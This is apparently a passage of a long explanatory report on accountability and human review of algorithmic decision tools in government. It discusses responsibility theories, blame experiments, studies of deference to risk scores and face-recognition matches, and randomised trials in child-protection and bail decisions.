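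The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be "in the position to understand", what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be able to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In one example from the paper, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for how it is used, while commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The paper concludes that this is arguably a responsibility gap, because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

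The benefit agency has the same problem, with the vendor's engineers in place of the programmers and the manager in place of the commanders. Unlike Matthias's gap, this one does not come from an unpredictable machine, so the organisation can close it by telling the manager about the fault. It is also debatable whether the gap exists. The manager had access to the annex, and if that counts as being in a position to understand the tool, the manager meets the condition and can be blamed. That is much harder to argue if the annex ran to two hundred pages of engineering notes. The paper puts some of the burden of understanding on designers, who have a duty not to make a system too difficult for users to check.

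Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. For example, a minister who chose a harsh tool in order to refuse as many people as possible would be fully in control of it.

### Accountability to a forum

Public accountability can begin before anyone has settled who deserves blame. Political scientist Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or the press. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. One can use this model to find where accountability has failed by checking whether the forum got the information, whether it could question the actor, and whether the actor could face consequences.

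The cleaner's appeal would go to a tribunal, which could see the payslip and reverse the refusal. But a tribunal looks at one file at a time and might treat the mistake as a caseworker's error. An auditor who compared a thousand refusals would notice the pattern. Parliament could question the minister about buying the tool, if its members knew it existed.

Madalina Busuioc applied Bovens's model to algorithms in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and found difficulties at each stage. Vendors may keep their models secret for commercial reasons, and some models are too complex for even experts with full access to explain. Officials who cannot understand a recommendation cannot properly justify following it. A forum that lacks technical knowledge will struggle to judge the answer it gets or decide who should face consequences. Busuioc therefore favours models that people can interpret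 for high-stakes decisions, and insists that agencies remain answerable for the tools they adopt.

A forum can also get full information and still not judge anyone. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, produced a detailed 567-page account but deliberately blamed no individuals, partly because its leaders feared that naming people would split the commission. Thompson argues that this omission made the report less useful to future officials. Likewise, if an inquiry into the benefit tool blamed only "systemic factors", the next manager would not learn that setting the target was a mistake.

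### Control of information

Forums and officials both depend on whoever gives them information. Political scientists call someone who delegates work a principal and the person or office that carries it out an agent, which here does not mean an AI agent. If principals cannot check everything, agents gain power over the result without any change in who has the formal right to decide.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of imperial China to show how people who control a ruler's information can influence his decisions. Emperors had the final say but could not read every report from a vast territory. Later emperors of the Tang dynasty wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used eunuchs of the inner court as messengers. Over time, the eunuchs began to choose which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems seemed urgent. Niu argues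 that search tools, rankings, summaries and ready-made drafts now play the same role. Approving a polished draft takes much less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, so officials have good reason to approve it.

In the invented case, the caseworker signed the refusal, but whoever decided that the summary page would show total income without the payslips had more influence over it. The comparison with the eunuchs is imperfect because they had ambitions and knew what they were withholding, while the designer of the summary page may never have thought about back pay. It is harder to blame anyone for this kind of influence, because nobody meant to use it.

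Niu also compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where the state was more capable and more digital, after allowing for the growth of AI in each country. Niu interprets this to mean that capable administrations absorb failures internally before the public sees them. But the same pattern would appear if these administrations made fewer mistakes, and Niu presents the analysis only as a plausibility check. For now, the argument rests more on history and logic than on these figures.

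### Whom citizens blame

Legal scholars have worried that algorithmic advice gives officials political cover by letting them share the blame when they follow it, and that officials who reject it will face more blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this on the American public. In every version of the scenario participants read, a judge granted probation to a repeat drunk driver, who later killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The study randomly varied whether the judge had received advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, both or neither, and whether the advice was probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge rejected. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. The analysis combined a sample of 923 people who had passed attention checks with another of 1,842.

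Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Participants blamed a judge who followed it slightly more than a judge who had no advice, by about 0.8 of a point on a ten-point scale. They blamed a judge who rejected it about 0.5 of a point more than one who had no advice. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. The advice had no effect on whether they would vote for the judge.

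These effects were small and disappeared in a second study with a new sample. That study gave some evidence that reactions depend on the person. People with more trust in experts blamed the judge more for rejecting the algorithm, and people who thought the judge had given up the duty to decide blamed the judge more for following it.

By contrast, in other experiments about biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, participants held the human less responsible when an AI system or a human adviser had contributed. The results may differ because people react differently to a biased decision than to a lenient one that ends in a death. In both sets of experiments, though, participants treated advice from an algorithm much like advice from a person.

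Explaining the tool may also have little effect on blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that whether an AI system was explainable did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. Participants blamed designers and users more when they considered the outcome unfair or harmful.

All these participants judged invented cases. An official may also care more about a newspaper, a supervisor or an appeal court than about average opinion. Officials may expect protection that the public would not give them, as Kentucky's judges seem to have done when the legislature recommended leniency.

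### What each of them owes

The agency owes the cleaner the unpaid benefit and help with any debts the refusal caused. It should provide both at once, and look for everyone else whose back pay the tool misread, without waiting for a decision about who is to blame.

The caseworker deserves little blame on the facts given, but would deserve more if they had noticed the odd payment and signed anyway. People who work with a tool every day are well placed to see that four minutes is too short to check someone's income, so the caseworker should warn the manager, provided the agency does not punish staff for doing so. The caseworker should also tell the tribunal honestly what they read before signing, even if it embarrasses the agency.

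The manager had most of the practical control and could have had someone decide fifty refusals a week again without a time limit. A manager who sets a target should give the agency's leaders and auditors evidence that staff can do the job within it. The case for blaming the manager is strong, and it is stronger if caseworkers had complained. Thompson cites pressure to finish quickly as an example of a risk that competent executives should anticipate.

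The minister could not have known about page 14 but could have asked for test results before approving the purchase. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political errors, which are failures to decide openly how to weigh one value against another. Accepting more wrong refusals to shorten the queue is a political choice. The minister must defend that choice to parliament, including an estimate of how many people it will harm, and cannot pass this duty to a caseworker or a supplier.

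The vendor disclosed the fault, but where anyone who could act on it was unlikely to see it. The vendor owed the agency a plain warning, and preferably also a notice on the caseworker's screen whenever a file contained an unusually large payment. Depending on the contract, it may also have to repay some of the agency's costs. A company does not normally answer to parliament as a minister does, so the agency should use the contract to give auditors access and require the vendor to report known faults.

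## Laboratory and survey experiments on algorithmic advice

A reviewer who catches most of a tool's mistakes can still make decisions worse overall by overturning correct outputs. Agencies can rarely count both the mistakes a reviewer corrects and the errors a reviewer introduces, because in many cases they never learn the right answer. Experimenters can count both by choosing cases where they already know it.

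### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If both kinds of error cost the same, review helps only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 5 percent of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 60 percent of the 500 wrong outputs, which removes 300 errors, but overturns 4 percent of the 9,500 right ones, which adds 380. The agency ends up with 580 errors instead of 500. The reviewer would break even by overturning about 3.2 percent of the right outputs.

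The same reviewer is a great help with a bad tool and a hindrance with a good one:

| Tool's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 320 | 1,120 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 396 | 436 |

One of the two errors often does more harm than the other. If leaving a wrong output in place does twice as much harm as overturning a right one, the reviewer of the 5 percent tool is worth having, because the 300 corrections count as 600 against the 380 new errors.

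The arithmetic also shows why an override rate is a poor measure of oversight. This reviewer overrides 680 outputs in 10,000, or 6.8 percent. A colleague who corrects only 20 percent of the wrong outputs but overturns 0.5 percent of the right ones overrides about 1.5 percent of all outputs and removes roughly 50 more errors than they add. An inspector looking for rubber-stamping would suspect the colleague, even though only the colleague improves the decisions.

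### Together, and against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Results were converted to standard deviations so that studies using different measures could be compared. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone. This loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when approving or refusing a claim. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, although this could be due to chance.

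The results depended largely on whether people or the AI system did the task better alone. When people outperformed the system, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the system outperformed people, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment in the review, which used the same design for several tasks, the system was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone were right 55 percent of the time on the reviews and 81 percent on the birds, and with the system they reached 69 and 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is a problem for agencies that buy a tool to improve on their staff's predictions, because those staff may not know when to rely on it.

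*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that newer systems would do better. The review's successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review, and finds the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This second comparison is less secure because it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

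For many public decisions, it is fairer to compare an official who uses the tool with an official working alone, because the law or the agency's own rules forbid the tool to decide by itself. By that standard, advice usually helped. When people with advice do worse than the person or the tool alone, whichever is better, it matters most if the agency claims that human review makes an accurate tool more accurate.

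### Three Dutch studies of deference

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether officials defer to a machine because it is a machine, which averages across tasks do not show. They gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. Participants acted as board members of a Dutch secondary school who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half read that an algorithm had produced the score, and half that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations, because the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst evaluation. Participants counted as following the score if they dismissed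 that teacher.

The first two studies used ordinary citizens, who can sit on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants. In the second and third studies, the low-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan-Dutch surname, El Amrani, for the rest. The researchers included only participants of Dutch descent in this comparison.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Followed the score, Dutch surname | Followed the score, Moroccan-Dutch surname |
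|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the three studies found more deference to the algorithm than to human experts. The differences among citizens could have been due to chance, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the experts. In every group, more than three quarters of participants disregarded the scores and dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. This independence was not necessarily good judgement, since if the scores really were 95 percent accurate, many participants were wrong to set them aside. The comparison also detects only extra deference to machines, so it would miss an official who deferred equally to software and to consultants.

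Alon-Barkat and Busuioc read the citizens' harsher treatment of the Moroccan-Dutch teacher as selective adherence. The evidence is modest, since the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers justify by having predicted its direction. Most of the difference also came from the group advised by consultants, where 12.9 percent followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2 percent against the Dutch one. In the group advised by the algorithm, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. The sample was too small to establish whether the bias differed between the two kinds of advice, but the results gave no sign that an algorithm makes it worse.

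The pattern reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to follow a low score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. The survey went out weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud and used an algorithm that took nationality into account. When asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal without prompting.

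Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations. Professional training might protect civil servants from prejudice, but other research has found discrimination among highly educated officials. The participants might have wanted to look unprejudiced, especially because a government panel had invited them. Or the scandal might have made them more alert to discrimination, which the researchers find most plausible. One result links the participants' distrust of algorithms to the scandal, because those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm's advice about as often as the consultants' advice. It is harder to say why the participants spared the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Concern about discrimination after the scandal and a wish to make a good impression would have led to the same answer, and the researchers had no survey of civil servants from before the scandal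 for comparison.

### How scores change the weight of risk

A score can also influence officials who don't think they are following it. If a judge detains more people after seeing risk scores, the judge may now think the defendants are more dangerous, or may simply tolerate less danger than before. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. Asking the same person for an estimate and a decision would have made everyone think about risk, so they assigned the two tasks to different people. Among 2,140 Americans recruited online, about three quarters made decisions and the rest estimated risk, and about half of each group saw a score. The researchers used the average estimate for each case to infer how risky it looked to the people making decisions.

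In one setting, participants approved or rejected government loans for home improvements, a kind of lending meant to help people on low incomes. The scores made participants' estimates of default risk more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. Green and Chen calculate that rejections would have fallen from about 22 to 15 percent if nothing else had changed, but the actual rate was about 23 percent. When participants perceived an applicant's risk as 30 percent, those with a score had an 18.8 percent chance of rejecting the loan, compared with 8.7 percent for those without one.

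In the other setting, where participants decided whether to detain defendants before trial, the scores made them respond more sharply to differences in risk. With the scores, participants were 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant whose risk they put at 30 percent and 8.7 points more likely to detain one whose risk they put at 60 percent. Detention fell overall, but more for white defendants than for Black defendants, whose perceived risk was higher on average. Green and Chen estimate that this change in how participants weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

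Participants who had seen risk scores gave risk more weight in their decisions but did not seem to notice the change, and afterwards they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. This is a problem for the reasoning in *State v. Loomis*, which relied on judges to know how far a score had influenced them.

Another possible explanation for the loan result is that the people making decisions paid less attention to the scores because, unlike the people estimating risk, they earned no bonus for accuracy. Rejections would then have stayed level without anyone becoming more cautious. The participants were also laypeople, and officials may respond to scores differently.

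### When the reviewer has nothing extra to go on

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people adjust a tool's advice where it most needs correcting. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test from nine facts about each student. They could choose advice from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some participants had to accept the advice unchanged, while others could adjust it.

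Participants chose the model 66 percent of the time when they had to accept its advice, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. They were also more confident in the predictions they had been free to change, but those predictions were slightly worse, off by 18.0 percentiles on average instead of 17.4. Participants changed 63 percent of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they did not focus on the worst ones. They adjusted 60 percent of recommendations with large errors (at least 26 percentiles) and 64 percent of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust, they made smaller changes to the recommendations with large errors.

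The gap between 60 and 64 percent is small, but useful reviewers would have produced a large gap in the other direction. Participants probably failed to do so because they saw only the nine facts the model used. If a student from a poor family with modest ambitions turned out to be brilliant at maths, the profile was misleading for both the model and the reviewer. The child-protection team in Colorado is better placed because it also hears the new allegation.

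Officials who review face recognition matches can compare the photographs themselves, but the remaining errors become harder to see as the system becomes more selective. The software scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match above a threshold that the agency sets. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are of people who look very much alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people false matches from four commercial algorithms, mixed with pairs of photographs that showed the same person. Reviewers missed 8.5 percent of the false matches at thresholds that let through between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people, and 21 percent at thresholds that let through between one in 100,000 and one in a million. A stricter setting therefore lowers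 both *e* and *c*. The algorithms were about equally accurate, but at the strictest settings reviewers missed nearly twice as many false matches from some as from others, so an agency that compares products only on accuracy could choose one whose errors its staff miss more often.

Reviewers caught 79 percent of the false matches at the strictest settings, but they also failed to confirm 33 percent of the true matches. At those rates, if both kinds of error are equally bad, review would do more good than harm only if more than about 30 percent of the software's matches were false. If accusing the wrong person is ten times as bad as missing the right one, the threshold drops to 4 percent. Both rates probably make ordinary work look harder than it is, because the researchers picked the hardest pairs of each kind. Nine of the 12 pairs each person saw were false matches, which may have made people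 more likely to answer "different".

The same figures give a rough idea of what to expect from the EU AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. If two such reviewers erred independently, only about 4 percent of the false matches would get past both, but both would confirm only about 45 percent of the true ones. In practice more false matches would get through, because a close lookalike who fools one reviewer will often fool the other.

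### Advice that a reviewer can check

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a court's ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded, as happens in most debt collection cases in Los Angeles. The county's Superior Court reviews up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 percent of them, defects such as a debt too old to sue over should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10 percent the court should have awarded less.

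The team worked with the court to build an assistant based on a large language model. For each requirement, the model first picks out relevant passages and tables from the case file. The software then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model recommends whether the requirement is met and cites the remaining passages, which the user can open on the original page.

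The experiment randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Averaged across the requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0 percent, and they took 25.9 percent less time. Accuracy improved most where students had to search many pages for one fact. For example, it rose from 86 to 95 percent on whether the evidence supported the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone, by one to three points. These differences were not statistically significant, but their direction is consistent with complementarity. Students accepted some wrong recommendations that they would probably have avoided without help, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

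Whether the answer can be looked up explains much of the contrast with the maths predictions. Someone who doubts the assistant's date for a last payment can check it on the cited page in less time than it would take to find the date unaided. A judge cannot check a risk score this way, because nothing in the file states whether the defendant will return to court.

Quick, convenient help may cause problems later. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared a chatbot that gave people instructions for a task, one that gave them answers, and one that gave both. Describing this line of research for policymakers, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people relied increasingly on formats built for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers. This reliance made them worse at noticing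 even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. An agency that measured only the first weeks would see faster work and few mistakes, and might conclude that its reviewers were doing well.

The Los Angeles assistant also gives direct answers, but it attaches the evidence. The students used it in a single four-hour session, which is too short to show whether they would still open the cited pages after six months of nearly always correct recommendations.

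### Explanations, training and deciding first

Legislators and designers often hope that explanations will make a tool easier to oversee. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In their 2026 analysis, they found that people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. They describe the later finding as exploratory because studies that offered explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

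The content of an explanation may matter more than its presence. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong advice, while explanations that helped people verify an answer reduced it. A language model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it reached the answer. Spatola, drawing on a Stanford analysis, writes that explanations help when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and when people have a reason to scrutinise the result. For example, a caseworker with four minutes per file will seldom read a page of reasons but might click on one highlighted payslip.

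The 2024 review also found no significant average benefit from telling reviewers how confident the tool is, perhaps because a confidence figure helps them decide where to look only if it is lower when the tool is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with AI systems that were each correct 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often a person and an AI system together outperformed either one alone. An agency could test a tool for this before buying it by checking whether its errors on old files cluster among the outputs it marked as uncertain.

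The experiments provide much less evidence about training. The Los Angeles students had 80 minutes of it, designed with a court attorney, but both groups took the same course, so its effect cannot be isolated. The face recognition reviewers had none. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to do better, and cite research in which inexperienced people became more accurate when told to compare specific facial features. That kind of training teaches people to do the task itself, which is different from teaching them to resist a recommendation. A warning about automation bias would not have helped Sele and Chugunova's participants, because they lacked the information to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. They also never learned how their predictions had turned out. Many officials do not learn this either, so they have little chance to improve through practice.

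Another proposal is for officials to record their own judgement before they see the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged a series of defendants, with support from a supposed AI system either before or after they made their judgements. Wrong support affected their judgements, particularly when it came first. This is good evidence that the order matters when the advice is wrong. When the advice is right, deciding first could do harm, because people tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion and may stick to a mistaken first answer. The method therefore probably raises both *c* and *f*, and is more promising for an unreliable tool than for a very accurate one. It also takes time, which may not suit an agency that bought the tool to clear a backlog. But it gives managers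 a record of the official's judgement before and after the advice, so they can see how often the advice changed a decision and, where the outcome becomes known, whether the change was an improvement.

Dividing a task between a person and a machine may work better than having the person check all of it. In a benefits office, for example, software could find the payslips and add them up, while the caseworker decided whether an unusual payment counted as income. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the machine in advance, too few for a firm result. In the larger 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better joint performance, measured against the better of the human or the machine alone, but this finding is also exploratory.

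### Caseloads, careers and long use

Green and Chen defend experiments with laypeople as a way to find problems before a tool affects anyone. They note that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as laypeople, and that similar earlier experiments found behaviour closely resembling that of judges using real risk scores. An agency could run such a test in a few weeks, whereas records of real use accumulate only after the tool has influenced thousands of decisions.

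Working conditions in these studies were very different from those in an agency. Each participant in the Dutch studies made one decision. Green and Chen's participants took 19 minutes on average. The law students in Los Angeles had ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, while court attorneys have about four minutes and no standard checklist. Even without the assistant, the students rejected more defective cases than the court had. Hurried attorneys might benefit more from the assistant than the students did, or they might accept its recommendations without opening the citations.

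Algorithmic advice is wrong far more often in experiments than in most offices, because researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond. A border officer may see thousands of true matches for every false one. People who rarely see an error may stop looking for errors, and their correction rate could be well below the rates measured in ten-minute experiments.

No participant's career depended on the answer either. A caseworker who overrides a score may have to justify the decision to a supervisor, and will remember it if the family later appears in the news. Spatola argues that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make it rational for employees to rely on the machine, whatever they think of a particular output. Real consequences could also make officials more careful than students paid a few francs for a good prediction. Experiments cannot show which effect is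 stronger, so trials with real cases are needed. The Los Angeles researchers are planning a year-long study with the court, long enough to see whether its staff keep checking the assistant's citations once they are used to it.

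## Randomised trials in working agencies and courts

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which real cases officials handle with a tool and which without. The two groups are alike on average, so if people in one group fare better by more than luck would explain, the tool is the likely reason. Unlike a laboratory experiment, a trial in an agency includes the pressures of real work, and researchers can follow the people affected for months afterwards.

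Comparisons of real decisions without random assignment are harder to interpret. An agency that buys a risk score may hire more staff in the same year, and caseworkers who choose when to open a tool may open it mostly for difficult families. Occasionally, an accident varies access to a tool much as random assignment would. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical constraint in one county's case management system that happened to vary screeners' access to a child-protection score.

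In field trials, a tool can rarely decide a real case by itself, so researchers have to estimate how well it would have done alone.

### A risk score for Colorado's child-protection teams

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in the Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomised by household whether the team deciding on an investigation could see the risk scores. The trial covered 4,681 children, who stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. An earlier trial in another agency had assigned the tool by team and day, so each new report made a family more likely to have received a score, which made it harder to compare families with and without scores.

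Teams could ignore the tool, but their notes record a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they had access to one. Grimon and Mills compared all the children whose teams had access with all those whose teams did not, so their results measure the effect of offering the tool, whether or not a team opened it.

The researchers measured outcomes using statewide hospital records. An agency's own records are a poor measure because an agency that gets better at choosing which families to investigate will also find more abuse. The researchers counted six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including visits for injuries, exposure to drugs and emergencies that proper care could have prevented. They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

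With the tool, injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time. Grimon and Mills had reported a fall of 29 percent in the January 2025 version of the paper. All six kinds of visit became less frequent, but none of the changes meets the usual 5 percent standard by itself. An index combining all six narrowly meets it, but the researchers had not specified that index before the trial. The share of children with extremely high harm scores fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent. That fall is much less likely to be due to chance, but they had not planned to test it either. These figures are reasonable evidence that the tool protected some children, but only weak evidence of how many.

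### What the score changed in the meetings

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They investigated about 30 percent of families with or without the tool, and in both groups a child's score had almost no bearing on the chance of an investigation, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score. No investigator visited these families, so the difference most likely reflects which families the teams chose not to investigate. The investigators, who could not see the score, also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6 percent when it did not.

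Grimon and Mills looked in the meeting notes for an explanation. Teams with the tool were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The researchers infer that because the score summarised a family's history, the team could concentrate on what had changed since the last report. Consistent with this, almost all the reduction in harm came from harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

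This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the word lists themselves, the differences are small, and the notes vary in quality. Any prompt to think about family history might have worked as well as a score from 1 to 20. For 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, workers looked for the score but found it temporarily unavailable. Those children fared no better than the ones whose teams had no access, which counts against the idea that checking the tool was enough by itself.

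The score may also have corrected a bias. Teams that could not see it investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other children with low scores, but the rates were similar when teams could see it. However, the trial included only 170 Black children. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong evidence that health gaps between groups had narrowed. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how a statistics program handled the test, and the narrowing they now report could be due to chance.

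### Would the score have done better alone?

No group of families had their cases decided by the score alone, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead worked out what such a rule would have done to the children in the group without the tool. They ranked these children by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30 percent. This left three situations:

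- Where the team and the rule agreed, the hospital records show what happened.
- Where the team investigated but the rule would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the tool.
- Where the rule would have investigated but the team did not, they subtracted an assumed benefit of a visit from the harm the child actually suffered. They repeated this for a range of benefits.

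Teams with the tool did better than this best case for the tool alone, unless a visit did far more good than seems realistic, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The assumptions favour the tool, so it would probably have done worse on its own than this estimate. The trial therefore supports complementarity but does not establish it.

The tool that the teams were compared with was also deliberately limited. A model that could read the new allegation might do better alone, but the trial did not include one.

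Grimon and Mills also examined whether teams should have deferred to the score a little more, as under Allegheny County's rule, which makes investigation the default for the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 and whom the team did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Teams that used the score at their own discretion were therefore already investigating most of the children a stricter rule is meant to catch.

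### A second child-protection trial, in Northampton County

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a risk score there using 4,752 referrals over 14 months. For some of these referrals, supervisors saw the score beside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

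Both counties' results favour giving officials a score, but the officials used it differently. Northampton's supervisors changed how they treated high-scoring children, while Colorado's teams did not. The stage of the decision may explain this. The Colorado teams were deciding whether to send an investigator, which often depends on what the caller alleges. Many high-scoring families there had also had a recent visit, so another might have added little. A supervisor allocating services and closer attention has more reason to focus on the children with the highest predicted risk.

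The outcome measures differ too, and Northampton's is harder to interpret. Later reports there may have fallen because families abused their children less, or partly because children in foster care no longer lived with the adults who might have been reported. In Colorado, the number of later reports did not change detectably. Reports from the police fell by 12.5 percent and reports from schools rose by 7.6 percent, but either change could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that such counts are a noisy measure of children's welfare.

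Removing a child from home unnecessarily is also a serious harm, and a fall in reports does not show whether the extra placements were right. An agency should be especially careful if its score predicts foster care, as Colorado's does. Officials who place more high-scoring children in care make the score's predictions come true, so the model would look more accurate even if those children could safely have stayed at home.

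### Bail decisions in Dane County

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a risk assessment, the Public Safety Assessment, for a random half of bail hearings. The tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

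To count the judge's errors, researchers would need to know how every defendant would behave on a signature bond, but they can observe this only for defendants who received one. When the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court without it, so researchers cannot count the needless bail decisions. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Random assignment makes it possible to measure the *change* in needless bail without knowing its level. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows that figure, but it must be about the same in both groups, because chance formed them. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of these people without the assessment and to 57 with it, the assessment has caused three more needless bail decisions per 100 defendants, whatever the true total. In symbols, let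 *r* be the share of defendants who receive a signature bond and behave well, and *n* the share who get cash bail needlessly. Since *r* + *n* is the same in both groups,

*n*(with) − *n*(without) = *r*(without) − *r*(with)

The other kind of error, giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, appears directly in the records. The change in the judge's error rate is the sum of the changes in the two kinds of error.

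The method requires that the assessment affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told defendants about their scores, this might change their behaviour directly and spoil the comparison.

Estimating how the recommendation would have done alone takes another step, because no defendant's bail depended on it alone. The hearings without the assessment fall into four groups:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Share of hearings | Behaviour on a signature bond |
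|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | Known |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | Known |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | Unknown |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | Unknown |

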